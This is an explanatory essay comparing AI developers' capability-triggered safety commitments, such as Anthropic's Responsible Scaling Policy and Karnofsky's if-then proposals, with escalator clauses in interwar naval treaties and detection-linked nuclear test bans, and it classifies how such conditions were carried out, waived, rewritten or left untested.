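# Capability-triggered commitments in arms control and AI safety

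## What is a capability-triggered commitment, and how can one tell whether it held?

A capability-triggered commitment is a promise whose terms change when its maker, a rival, or the technology in general reaches a stated level of technical ability. Governments wrote such promises into naval treaties between the world wars, and later into nuclear agreements and export controls. Since late 2023, companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) have written them into their safety policies.

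In March 1936 the United States, France and the British Empire signed the *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, which capped battleships at 35,000 tons. Under Article 25, if a country outside the treaty authorised, built or acquired a ship over the limits, each signatory could exceed them too, as far as it thought its national security required. In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promises to keep a set of protections around models that can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons. Article 25 lifted a restraint when a rival grew more dangerous, while Anthropic's policy imposes one when the company's own product does.

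### The parts of a commitment

Different as they are, both promises break down into the same seven parts.

| Part | 1936 treaty, Article 25 | Anthropic's policy, version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity measured | Tonnage and gun calibre of an outsider's ships | Help a model gives toward a chemical or biological weapon |
| Threshold | For battleships, 35,000 tons and 14-inch guns | "Significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds |
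| Who measures | Nobody named; each signatory judges for itself | Anthropic's staff, with the last word left to the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" |
| Consequence | Signatories may exceed the limits | Anthropic keeps up answer filters, access controls, attack testing and security controls |
| Deadline | Three months after the first notice | None; the protections already run and must continue |
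| Who may change the text | The signatories, by agreement | The board, on a proposal from the same two officers, after consulting a separate trust |
| How a party leaves | No general exit before 31 December 1942, though a party at war could suspend its obligations | No exit clause; the board can amend the policy |

Many of the problems start in the first row. A battleship's displacement is easy to define (the treaty does so in one paragraph, which specifies that fuel is excluded) and is a fair guide to fighting power. There is no such unit for the danger of an AI model, so regulators often use a proxy, a quantity that is easy to measure and stands in for the danger. One common choice is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, EU law presumes that a model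 trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP matches the most advanced models, and its provider must notify the Commission within two weeks. The provider may argue that the presumption is wrong in its case, and the Commission must adjust the threshold as technology advances. Both provisions allow for cases where compute is a poor guide to danger. The choice of threshold also depends on what the drafters fear as much as on any fact about models. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), sets its threshold for monitoring at 10²² FLOP, a thousand times lower than the EU's.

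The alternative is a capability evaluation, which is one or more tests of whether a model can do a particular dangerous thing. It measures the danger more directly than a count of operations does, but it depends far more on the judgment of whoever runs it.

That is why the third row matters. The 1936 signatories had to tell one another the displacement and guns of each new ship at least four months before laying the keel. Countries outside the treaty didn't have to report this, but their ships were the ones that could set off the trigger. Anthropic, by contrast, can examine its own models as closely as it likes, but it has a large stake in the result.

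The wording of the consequence also affects whether a commitment can be broken. "May" suits Article 25, which grants a freedom, but it makes a clause meant to impose a duty almost impossible to break. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a comparison of twelve companies' policies, quotes a promise by the developer xAI that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if risks are "material and unjustifiable." The 2025 text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* was firmer because it tied the duty to an event. The company could deploy or store a model that had passed a threshold only once it had the stronger safeguards in place.

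A withdrawal clause lets a party leave the whole agreement after giving notice. The usual form in nuclear arms control, found in the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, allows a party to withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its "supreme interests", and it alone judges whether they have. Such a clause contains no threshold, but it affects every trigger in the same treaty, because a government that dislikes what a condition requires can leave instead. Article 25 was a narrower release clause, which frees a party from particular limits and leaves the rest of the agreement in force. A signatory that built bigger ships still had to send the ships' particulars to the other signatories before laying the keels.

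### Four directions

When a trigger fires, a limit can tighten, loosen or expire, or a party can be released from it. Anthropic's limits tighten. The 1936 treaty provided for the other three outcomes. Its 14-inch cap on battleship guns rose to 16 inches if any signatory of the 1922 Washington naval treaty failed to accept the lower figure by April 1937. That trigger was a missing signature, so it tracked capability only indirectly, though a navy that refused the cap presumably meant to build larger guns. Article 25 allowed a party to be released from the treaty's limits, and the whole treaty expired at the end of 1942.

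One can tell whether a commitment has expired by checking the date, without measuring anything. Expiry belongs here because the date can serve as a guess about how long a technical situation will last. The 1936 signatories planned a conference for 1941 to reconsider ship and gun sizes based on what they had learned by then about designing and building them.

The likely bias in measurement also depends on the direction. A party has a reason to judge that the threshold was crossed early if the trigger gives it more freedom, and late or never if the trigger imposes a burden.

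### Karnofsky's case for deciding in advance

Applied to AI, such a commitment names a dangerous capability and the protections that it calls for. A developer whose model reaches the capability must have those protections working, and must hold back the model's release or further development until it does. Holden Karnofsky worked out the idea for AI in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities. The Carnegie Endowment published his primer, *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, in September 2024, and he joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025.

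His worked example concerns a malicious person with a college education, no relevant expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend. The "tripwire" is a model that can advise this person well enough to give them a substantial chance, say more than 10 percent, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. Once a model can do that, its developer may offer it only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice, and must store its weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. A developer that can't do both should neither deploy the model nor keep it.

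Capability-triggered commitments are attractive because people can agree on the response without agreeing on when the danger will come. Someone who expects the capability next year would expect protections soon, while someone who expects it in fifty years, or never, has agreed to little more than running some tests. Karnofsky also saw practical benefits: evaluation designers know what to look for, security teams can plan backwards from a forecast, and regulators can later adopt whatever works.

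Knowing when a model has reached the tripwire is harder. The ideal experiment would give some novices the model and others only search engines and textbooks, then compare how many managed to build and release the weapon. Nobody can run that experiment. Researchers can instead set laboratory tasks of similar difficulty with a harmless organism or, at far lower cost, ask the model questions about biology and chemistry. Most evaluations in 2024 used such questions. A model that fails these easy tests is probably far from the tripwire, but one that passes may be near it or nowhere close, so the tests stop being informative once models improve enough to pass them.

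Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposed a backstop he called "limit evals", the hardest tests anyone could in principle run within a year or so. One such test would check whether a model can guide an amateur through the whole of a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. A model that passed might still lack the dangerous ability, but there would be no practical way left to check, so the developer should arguably act as though the commitment had been triggered. This rule about the burden of proof matters because without it a developer can remain unsure indefinitely.

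The same paper restricts tripwires to risks whose remedies are difficult or slow to prepare, and whose damage could run to tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. This restriction makes sense, because if a remedy is easy, a company should adopt it now instead of promising to do so later. But it also means that a properly chosen if-then commitment will be hard to keep once it is triggered.

### The price on the day

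The basic objection to all such promises is that they are much easier to make than to keep. The sceptic who signed because the danger looked decades away never agreed to make sacrifices soon, and the compromise that made agreement easy has only postponed the dispute until money is at stake.

Karnofsky has since supplied some of the best evidence for the objection. In a February 2026 post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he described the pressure inside Anthropic as its models approached the more demanding thresholds. Declaring that a model had crossed one would have obliged the company to pause or slow down unilaterally, and he felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". He did not think the company had made unreasonable calls. His account supported his argument for removing the implied duty to pause, but it is first-hand, and the pressure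 he described is what one would expect given the incentives.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a study of how the United States might reassure rivals about powerful AI, distinguishes a commitment, a pledge about future action, from a credible commitment, one that adversaries believe. A government can make a pledge credible by giving something up, or by making the forbidden act difficult or impossible for itself. A policy that a company's own board can amend does little to make the forbidden act harder. One commenter under the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argued that nobody has committed to pausing "if you can simply change the commitment any time".

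Karnofsky calls rigid promises a "double-edged sword". They make it harder to do the wrong thing later if the drafters foresaw the situation correctly, but harder to do the right thing if they didn't. He adds that he never needed the promises to be ironclad, because companies work to avoid the embarrassment of falling short of their own published standards.

He can also point out that his Carnegie Endowment primer suggested from the start that developers reserve the right to stop complying if someone outside the scheme was close to building more capable models. Article 25 gave signatories a similar right in 1936 but required more procedure. A signatory had to state the nature and extent of its departure and the reasons for it, consult the others, and wait three months. The nearest equivalent for AI is METR's suggested wording, under which a developer would have to tell its employees, board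 and state authorities that it was invoking the clause and that its work was no longer safe.

The commenter seems right about what "commitment" ordinarily means. If the maker of a promise can rewrite it alone, only concern for reputation holds them to it. Whether that is enough is an empirical question, and so is whether treaties, which have more demanding procedures, do any better.

### Outcome labels

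Answering it means looking at what became of each condition when it came due. Six labels cover the cases.

- **Carried out:** the trigger fired and the stated consequence followed.
- **Waived:** the trigger fired, and a party chose not to use a freedom or not to enforce a duty.
- **Rewritten:** someone changed the text before the condition bound, or as it did.
- **Evaded:** a party kept its conduct just under the threshold.
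- **Lapsed:** time ran out and nobody renewed the limit.
- **Untested:** the trigger never fired.

Each label applies to a condition on a particular occasion, so one clause can receive several labels over time. A label does not mean that the outcome was good or bad. When states carry out a release clause, for example, they remove a limit. Waiving a condition can be restraint, as when a navy waives its right to build bigger ships, or a broken promise, as when a company waives its own duty to add safeguards.

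A commitment is evaded when a party stays within the limit but still creates the danger the limit was meant to prevent. A shipyard that designs a 35,000-ton battleship because the treaty limit is 35,000 tons is doing what the drafters wanted. Evasion would be a developer stopping just short of a compute threshold and getting the same ability by other means. In that case, the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models.

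A commitment counts as "rewritten" if its requirement changed, whether or not the change was justified. In 2024 Anthropic reported that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. Its new policy extended the interval to six months because Anthropic judged that rushed tests were worse. Anthropic may well be right about that, but the commitment was still rewritten.

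Whether an agreement is still in force does not show whether its trigger was met or its commitment kept. Suppose that in 1937 a country outside the naval treaty had laid down a 40,000-ton battleship. If the signatories had invoked Article 25 and built to match, the clause would have worked as written and the treaty would have survived, but without its tonnage limit. They could also have held back, waiving the clause and keeping both the treaty and the limit. If no such ship had ever appeared, the treaty's survival would not have shown whether the clause worked. A treaty can also end without any condition failing, by expiring on the date its drafters chose.

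The same is true of company policies. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* was still in force on 2 December 2026, in its ninth version since September 2023. To learn whether one of its thresholds ever worked, one has to find the text that applied on the day a model reached that threshold and compare it with what the company did next.

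## Did nuclear test bans tighten as detection improved?

For decades, governments negotiating over nuclear testing said they would ban the tests they could detect. This was a verification condition, which makes a limit depend on whether anyone can check compliance. In practice, the bans were only loosely tied to improvements in detection. If governments had meant the condition literally, the bans would have tightened as detection improved.

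The dispute was mostly about underground explosions, because tests in the atmosphere scatter debris that other countries can collect. An underground explosion shakes the ground much as an earthquake does, so a monitoring network has to both detect the signal and distinguish it from an earthquake. If a treaty limits the size of tests, the network must also estimate the yield (the energy released) in kilotons. One kiloton is roughly the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT.

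### The moratorium of 1958

In spring 1958 President Eisenhower proposed that Western and Soviet scientists study whether a test ban could be policed. The Conference of Experts met in Geneva that July and August. According to the National Academies' mid-1980s history *Nuclear Test Bans*, the experts concluded that about 160 to 170 manned posts, ten ships and on-site inspections could identify explosions as small as 1 to 5 kilotons. Talks on a complete ban opened on 31 October, and the United States and Britain stopped testing for a year on condition that the Soviet Union did too.

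The Soviet Union exploded two more bombs, on 1 and 3 November. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?*, written that December, Eisenhower reclaimed the freedom to test but held off to see what the Soviets would do. They stopped, and none of the three powers tested again for almost three years.

Meanwhile, new American data suggested that the smallest explosion the network could identify was about twice as large as the experts had thought. American scientists also calculated that a bomb fired in a huge cavity would produce a signal at least 100 times weaker, a technique called decoupling. Soviet delegates dismissed this as an excuse to avoid agreement, while American opponents of a ban called it proof that nobody could verify one.

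Eisenhower let the formal moratorium expire at the end of 1959 but promised to announce any new tests in advance. The Soviet government had said it would not test as long as the West did not. When France, which had not joined a moratorium, exploded its first bomb in February 1960, Moscow called the test a cover for Western testing. On 30 August 1961, the Soviet government announced that it would resume testing. It carried out 30 atmospheric tests within 60 days, with more explosive power than all previous tests combined, and President Kennedy ordered American testing to restart at once.

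### Magnitude 4.75

In early 1960 the United States had tried to avoid the scientific dispute by proposing to ban only tests the network could verify. Its draft treaty tied the limit to detection more directly than any other test ban proposal. It covered tests in the atmosphere and under water, tests in space as far out as instruments could detect them, and underground tests above seismic magnitude 4.75. Joint research would then lower the underground limit.

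The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group* records a January 1960 meeting at which officials discussed the threshold. Eisenhower's science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, brought a table comparing the options. Magnitude 4.75 corresponded to about 19 kilotons in the rock of an early Nevada test, and above it the network would fail to identify about 25 Soviet earthquakes a year. At magnitude 4.25, or 3.3 kilotons, it would fail to identify 245. A low threshold would therefore require many inspections, while a high one would make it hard to justify putting any monitoring posts in the Soviet Union.

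Testing needs also affected the choice of threshold. The Atomic Energy Commission, which built the bombs, preferred a threshold of 5 but would accept 4.75, and acting Secretary of State Douglas Dillon was willing to adjust it somewhat for military reasons. Dillon also pointed out that the limit applied to the signal, so a country could legally test a 30-kiloton bomb if it muffled the explosion enough.

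The U.S. State Department's *Tabs A and B to Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals* (1960) includes a draft instruction to the American negotiators that referred to "lowering [or eliminating]" the threshold as detection methods improved. Two objections to this approach were unrelated to seismology. The Atomic Energy Commission wanted the bracketed words deleted. At the earlier meeting, Defense Secretary Thomas Gates had questioned even stressing that the United States could do better later, because this implied that the first threshold was too high.

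The Soviet Union accepted the general approach but wanted a moratorium on smaller tests during the research. Eisenhower agreed in principle, but the two sides still had to settle the length of the moratorium and the number of inspections. The leaders hoped to do so at a summit, which collapsed after Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane in May 1960. Kennedy revived the plan in 1961 and asked for 12 to 20 inspections a year, while the Soviet Union offered three. The negotiations were already stuck when the Soviet Union resumed testing, and no treaty with a falling threshold took effect.

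### Why the 1963 treaty left out underground tests

By early 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union looked close to a complete ban. Kennedy had lowered his demand to seven inspections a year, and Khrushchev was offering two or three. The United States wanted eight to ten unmanned seismic stations on Soviet soil, and the Soviet Union offered three. Some participants saw five inspections as the obvious compromise, but the National Academies' history suggests that neither leader felt politically secure enough to propose it. The two sides also had not settled how inspectors would work.

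On 2 July Khrushchev withdrew the offer of inspections, saying the West would use them for spying. He proposed instead to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Negotiators in Moscow finished the Limited Test Ban Treaty in ten days. The treaty needed no inspectors because each country could monitor those environments with its own instruments.

The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty is the strongest evidence for the view that detection decided what governments banned. It covered the tests that outsiders could detect reliably and left out underground tests, whose detection was disputed. But the American military also strongly preferred this outcome. The Joint Chiefs of Staff supported ratification only after the administration accepted four safeguards, including continued underground testing and readiness to resume atmospheric tests. The end of American and Soviet atmospheric tests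 also relieved most of the public pressure for a wider ban, and serious negotiations on one did not resume for 14 years.

### 150 kilotons

The next limit came from a summit in mid-1974, when President Nixon was close to resigning over Watergate and needed a success. He and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, had no agreement on long-range missiles ready to sign, so they signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty instead. It limited underground weapon tests to 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb.

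*The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) traces the origin of the 150-kiloton limit. The head of the US arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons. Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow, and overnight Defense Secretary James Schlesinger insisted on at least 150. Seismic stations outside the Soviet Union could readily have monitored any of these limits. The highest had the least effect on American weapons work. It also removed a possible Soviet advantage, since very large tests in Nevada damaged buildings in Las Vegas, while the Soviet Union had an isolated site in the Arctic.

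In 1960 the United States offered a limit of about 19 kilotons. In 1974, after 14 more years of seismic research, it signed a treaty with a limit of 150 kilotons, nearly eight times as high. The comparison is a little unfair because the 1960 plan assumed monitoring posts and inspections inside the Soviet Union, while the 1974 treaty relied on distant stations. That difference might explain a limit of 75 kilotons, but it doesn't explain why the limit was doubled to 150.

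The 150-kiloton limit did not take effect until 31 March 1976. In the meantime, the United States tested prototypes at two to seven times the limit, including warheads for the MX and Trident II missiles, and assumed the Soviet Union was doing the same. A companion treaty in 1976 applied the same limit to individual explosions for peaceful purposes such as digging canals. Because designers cannot predict yields exactly, the two governments agreed not to treat one or two slight, unintended breaches a year as violations.

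Both governments said they would observe the limit, but the US Senate did not approve the treaty until 1990. The delay made verification harder because the two sides were to exchange test data only on ratification. Each would have given the other geological data and the yields of two past explosions from each distinct testing area, which the other side could have used to calibrate its instruments. The uncertainty caused by the lack of this data became an argument against ratifying.

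### From magnitude to yield

Seismologists estimate the yield of a distant explosion from the strength of its P waves, the compression waves that usually arrive first. They convert the size of the wave into a magnitude, *m*, and use the relation

*m* = *a* + *b* log₁₀ *Y*

where *Y* is the yield in kilotons and *a* and *b* come from past explosions of known yield. To get the yield, one turns the formula around: *Y* = 10^((*m* − *a*)/*b*).

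The constants vary by location. *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions* (Khalturin, Rautian and Richards, 1998) gives *a* = 3.92 and *b* = 0.81 for Nevada, and *a* = 4.45 and *b* = 0.75 for the main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. For a signal of magnitude 6.1, the Kazakh constants give an exponent of (6.1 − 4.45)/0.75 = 2.2, or about 158 kilotons. The Nevada constants give an exponent of 2.69, or about 491 kilotons. The same signal could therefore come from a test at roughly the legal limit or from one more than three times the limit.

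The reason is that the rock deep under Nevada is hot and absorbs much of the seismic wave, while the old, cold rock under Kazakhstan transmits it well. American scientists had seen this effect by the mid-1960s. When they applied the Nevada formula to an 80-kiloton explosion in Alaska, where the rock also transmits waves well, they estimated its yield at 300 kilotons.

American analysts therefore kept the Nevada formula but subtracted a correction, or "bias", from Soviet magnitudes. *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) gives the high-yield Nevada relation as log₁₀ *Y* = 1.25*m* − 4.95, where *Y* is the yield in kilotons and *m* is the magnitude. Each tenth of a magnitude unit in the correction lowers the estimated yield by about a quarter, and a correction of 0.4 divides it by about 3.2. For a Soviet test of magnitude 6.1, a correction of 0.4 lowers the estimate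 from about 470 kilotons to about 150.

| Correction subtracted | Estimated yield |
|---|---|
| None | 473 kilotons |
| 0.20, the US government's choice in 1977 | 266 kilotons |
| 0.35 | 173 kilotons |
| 0.40 | 150 kilotons |
| 0.45, Evernden and Marsh's figure for Semipalatinsk | 130 kilotons |

Seismic yield estimates also had random error. In the 1970s and 1980s, officials usually put the uncertainty at a factor of two, meaning that 95 percent of measurements of a 150-kiloton explosion would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. A country could not rely on this error to hide a violation, because it could not control whether a test would measure too low or too high. A 300-kiloton test had about one chance in 40 of measuring at or below the 150-kiloton limit, and the same chance of measuring above 600. Combining estimates from independent kinds of seismic wave reduces the random error. With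 three methods, each good to a factor of two, the uncertainty falls to a factor of 2^(1/√3), or about 1.5. Combining estimates does not fix a wrong bias correction, which shifts them all in the same direction.

### The accusations and the joint experiment

Soon after the limit took effect in 1976, the US Air Force's monitoring centre began reporting Soviet tests well above 150 kilotons. The Carter administration protested privately, and Moscow rejected the charge. In 1977 the centre's scientific panel agreed unanimously that a bias correction was necessary, but recommended only about half the correction the data supported, to avoid underestimating Soviet explosions. Such caution is reasonable in a military estimate, but using the same estimate to judge compliance was bound to make legal explosions near the limit look like violations.

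In January 1984 President Reagan told Congress that the Soviet Union had "likely" violated the treaty. That March, *A Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) treated the violations as fact and criticized the treaty for lacking any guarantee of verification. Critics also pointed out that the largest Soviet explosions in Kazakhstan had grown markedly about two years after the limit took effect, though the Soviet Union may have moved its larger tests there from the Arctic.

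The best public review is *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. Depending on the method, about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had best estimates above the 150-kiloton limit, as did about the same number of American tests. If a country tests at exactly 150 kilotons, about half its tests will measure high, so the agency judged the Soviet pattern consistent with compliance. Evernden and Marsh agreed, although several big tests still averaged about 175 kilotons even with their larger correction. They attributed this to possible small errors in the formula or the correction.

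Van der Vink directed the agency's study, and Paine worked for an environmental group that had set up seismic stations around the Soviet test site, so their paper is not an independent check on the agency's work. Livermore's own statistical study is better evidence. It found the Soviet tests consistent with the limit, even though Livermore, like the other American weapons laboratories, opposed a complete test ban.

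Reagan wanted a different method, called CORRTEX. Technicians lower a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable, and the wave's speed gives the yield. The administration said that this was accurate to a factor of 1.3, and the Office of Technology Assessment answered that seismic methods could do about as well once the test site was calibrated. CORRTEX also works only when the host country announces a test and invites foreigners to it, so it could not detect secret tests and was useless for policing a complete ban. Van der Vink and Paine quote Frank Gaffney, a former Pentagon official, who wrote in 1988 that officials hoping to slow progress toward a ban regarded these limitations as "virtues". Gaffney was arguing against a test ban, which makes him a credible source on this point.

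In the Joint Verification Experiment of August and September 1988, each country let the other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at its own test site. CORRTEX reportedly measured the Nevada explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, over the limit. American officials insisted that the true yield was under the limit, and the Soviet press reported that distant Soviet seismic stations had measured 140 kilotons. The excess was within CORRTEX's normal error, but the United States had been accusing the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit on similar evidence.

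A new protocol, signed in June 1990, let each side measure the other's tests on site when their planned yield exceeded 50 kilotons. The Senate then consented unanimously, and the treaty entered into force on 11 December 1990, which the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *TTBT Fact Sheet* (2017) gives as the ratification date. The Soviet Union had already carried out its last nuclear test on 24 October, so the United States had no Soviet explosions to measure after spending most of a decade securing the right to do so.

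### The Hatfield-Exon-Mitchell law

The Soviet Union had already begun a testing moratorium in August 1985 and offered to make it permanent if the United States joined. Reagan declined, and Soviet tests resumed in February 1987. Mikhail Gorbachev announced another one-year halt in October 1991, and France halted its own tests in April 1992. That September the US Congress passed the Hatfield-Exon-Mitchell amendment, which stopped American tests until July 1993 and allowed at most 15 after that, mostly to make weapons safer. It banned American tests after 30 September 1996 unless a foreign state tested.

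The United States never used the 15 tests. In July 1993 President Clinton extended the moratorium for as long as no other nation tested. China tested that October, and he kept the moratorium anyway.

India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, and on a plain reading of the law, the American ban on testing lifted at once. The United States did not resume testing. The most obvious reason is that the law allowed testing but did not require it. President Clinton had signed a complete test ban in 1996 and was trying to persuade the Senate to approve it. He was also imposing sanctions on India and Pakistan for their tests.

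The United States also had little to gain from testing. American engineers learn nothing from an Indian explosion about whether American warheads still work, so the event that freed the United States to test gave it no reason to do so. Having already conducted more than 1,000 tests, the United States also had the most to lose from a general resumption. Experts made this argument again in 2025, warning that renewed American testing would give other countries a chance to catch up (Losey 2025, *Experts*). North Korea's six tests since 2006 have not changed the American decision.

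### The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty

The treaty that Clinton signed on 24 September 1996 bans every nuclear explosion, however small. Hall (2026), in *30 years later*, recounts that the Geneva talks, which required consensus, ended that August without it. India had blocked consensus, so supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly. The treaty enters into force only when 44 named states, all of which had nuclear reactors when it was drafted, have ratified it, so each of them has a veto. India, Pakistan and North Korea have never signed, and the United States, China, Israel, Egypt and Iran have signed but not ratified.

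Clinton accepted a complete ban on the basis of six safeguards, much as Kennedy had accepted the four from the Joint Chiefs. Five were promises to maintain warheads without explosions, keep the laboratories strong, preserve the ability to resume testing, and improve monitoring and intelligence. The sixth was a trigger under which the president, in consultation with Congress, would be prepared to withdraw from the treaty and test if the secretaries of defense and energy could no longer certify high confidence in a warhead type critical to deterrence. The two secretaries have reviewed the stockpile every year since, and no review has led a president to invoke the safeguard.

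The sixth safeguard is better designed than the 1992 law because it is tied to the reason the United States might need to test. Its weakness is that it relies on the judgment of institutions that have often wanted to keep testing. So far they have judged testing unnecessary despite their supposed interest in it, perhaps because the simulations and laboratory experiments that replaced it also brought them funding.

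The US Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on 13 October 1999. Only 48 senators voted for it and 51 voted against, far short of the two-thirds majority it required. Opponents argued that monitors would miss very small tests and that the substitutes for testing were unproven. Russia ratified the treaty in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in November 2023 to match the American position. It remained a signatory, and President Putin had said in February 2023 that Russia would test only if the United States did first.

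In October 2025 President Trump ordered tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025), a podcast recorded days later, describes the resulting confusion. Trump had addressed the order to the Department of War, although the Department of Energy is responsible for testing nuclear weapons, and some people thought he meant missiles. The energy secretary said the planned tests involved no nuclear explosions. *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026) reports that Trump accused Russia and China of testing and that both deny it.

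The Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* notes that the treaty was still not in force on its thirtieth anniversary in September 2026. North Korea's 2017 explosion was then still the last test that any country had announced. The argument over detection has returned to a concern from 1959, that a country could muffle a nuclear test by conducting it in an underground cavity. Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, describes an American experiment to help detect such tests, which China allegedly conducts in secret.

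### Detection or political will?

Limits on nuclear tests did not tighten steadily as detection improved. In 1960 the United States offered to ban tests above about 19 kilotons, but in 1974 it signed a limit of 150 kilotons. By 1988 almost all experts agreed that seismologists could monitor tests above 10 kilotons well, even if a country was determined to cheat. The Office of Technology Assessment described how a treaty might start at that limit and lower it as monitors gained experience, which was essentially the 1960 plan. The limit stayed at 150 kilotons until testing stopped. In 1996 the United States signed a ban on tests of any size, although every seismic network has some size below which it cannot monitor tests reliably.

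The Carter administration's talks are further evidence that political will mattered. By about 1980, American, Soviet and British negotiators had settled most of the verification problems for a complete ban, agreeing on ten unmanned monitoring stations each in the United States and the Soviet Union, though issues such as the number of stations in Britain remained. But the talks had already slowed because the administration did not want to endanger its missile treaty, and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan ended them.

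"Political will" is a convincing explanation here because documents show officials' motives separately from the results: the Atomic Energy Commission's deletion in 1960, Schlesinger's 150 kilotons, and Gaffney's remark about CORRTEX. Without such evidence the explanation can be empty, since one can always say afterward that a government that signed had the will and one that refused lacked it. Van der Vink and Paine draw the same conclusion, and blame a system in which the institutions that judged whether a treaty was verifiable also opposed further limits.

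Still, they probably give detection too little credit. Kennedy could not have got the 1963 treaty through the Senate if the Soviet Union could have tested secretly in the atmosphere. The seismic stations installed in the Soviet Union from 1986 also removed a respectable argument against a complete ban. Better detection helped leaders who already wanted tighter limits to defend them, but it never forced a reluctant government to accept one.

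Governments mostly waived clauses that freed them to test, and they never adopted the one limit designed to tighten automatically. Two of the labels below are debatable. The Soviet resumption of 1961 counts as "carried out" only if France's tests were "Western" ones. The 2025 order counts as "waived" only if we accept Trump's claim that other countries were already testing.

| Condition | When it came due | Outcome |
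|---|---|---|
| The United States may test if the Soviet Union does | November 1958 | Waived |
| The Soviet Union refrains only while the West does | February 1960; Soviet tests resumed in 1961 | Carried out |
| The magnitude 4.75 limit falls as detection improves | Never adopted | Untested |
| The Soviet halt becomes permanent only if the United States joins | 1985–87; the United States declined and Soviet tests resumed | Carried out |
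| The United States ratifies the 150-kiloton limit once verification improves | 1990 | Carried out |
| Clinton's moratorium lasts only while no other nation tests | October 1993 | Waived |
| The Hatfield-Exon-Mitchell ban lifts if a foreign state tests | May 1998 | Waived |
| The comprehensive treaty enters into force when 44 states ratify | Not met | Untested |
| The United States is prepared to leave that treaty if confidence in a critical warhead fails | Not met | Untested |
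| Russia tests if the United States does | Not met | Untested |
| The United States tests "on an equal basis" with others | October 2025, by Trump's account; no known explosion by autumn 2026 | Waived so far |

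## What happened when a rival's warships could release a navy from its limits?

The navies of the 1930s used their right to exceed agreed limits, unlike most governments that had a right to resume nuclear testing. Two limits on battleships rose between April 1937 and June 1938, the first because Japan would not accept a lower limit and the second because Japan would not disclose what it was building.

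### From Washington to London

In February 1922 the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed a treaty in Washington to end a race in battleships. The treaty limited each battleship to 35,000 tons and its guns to 16-inch calibre (Foreign Relations of the United States, *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, 1922). It also capped each navy's total battleship tonnage at 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. With a few exceptions, the signatories could not start new battleships until November 1931, and a treaty signed in London in 1930 extended this pause to the end of 1936.

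The drafters expected technology to change. Article XXI required the United States to call a conference as soon as possible after the treaty's first eight years, to consider amendments in view of "possible technical and scientific developments". By the time those eight years ended in August 1931, the five powers had renegotiated in London, and no separate technical conference seems to have followed. The same article let a country that felt less secure call the others to a meeting, but that country could not build anything extra unless they all agreed to amend the treaty.

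That was little help against a rival outside the limits. The *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* of 1930 capped cruisers, destroyers and submarines only for the United States, the British Commonwealth and Japan, because France and Italy stayed out of that part. Article 21 therefore gave the three a way to respond to other countries' building. Diplomats called this an "escalator clause". The *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* of 1936 had several such clauses.

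| Clause | Who could invoke it, and on what evidence | Notice | New limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1930, Article 21: cruisers, destroyers, submarines | Any of the three, if in its own opinion an outsider's new ships materially affected its security | A statement of the increase and the reasons; no waiting period | Whatever increase it specified; the other two could add in proportion |
| 1936, Article 4: battleship guns | Nobody; automatic if a Washington signatory had not accepted 14 inches by 1 April 1937 | None | 16 inches |
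| 1936, Article 6: cruisers | Any signatory, if in its own opinion any country's cruiser-building materially affected its security | Reasons, then the usual four months' warning of each ship | 10,000 tons instead of 8,000, and 8-inch guns |
| 1936, Article 25: battleships, aircraft carriers, submarines | Any signatory, if an outsider authorised, built or acquired a ship over the limits | Reasons, consultation and three months | None stated |
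| 1936, Article 26: any other change | Any signatory, if in its own opinion the change materially affected its security | Reasons, consultation and three months | That year's building programme could change, but the limits on size and guns stayed |

Article 25 was the most powerful of these. One navy's notice freed all the signatories after the three months, and the only check on their departures from the limits was a duty to seek agreement on keeping them small. Of the four clauses that a government had to invoke, only Article 25 required a particular fact, the existence or authorisation of a ship over the limits, while the other three depended on a government's opinion of its own security.

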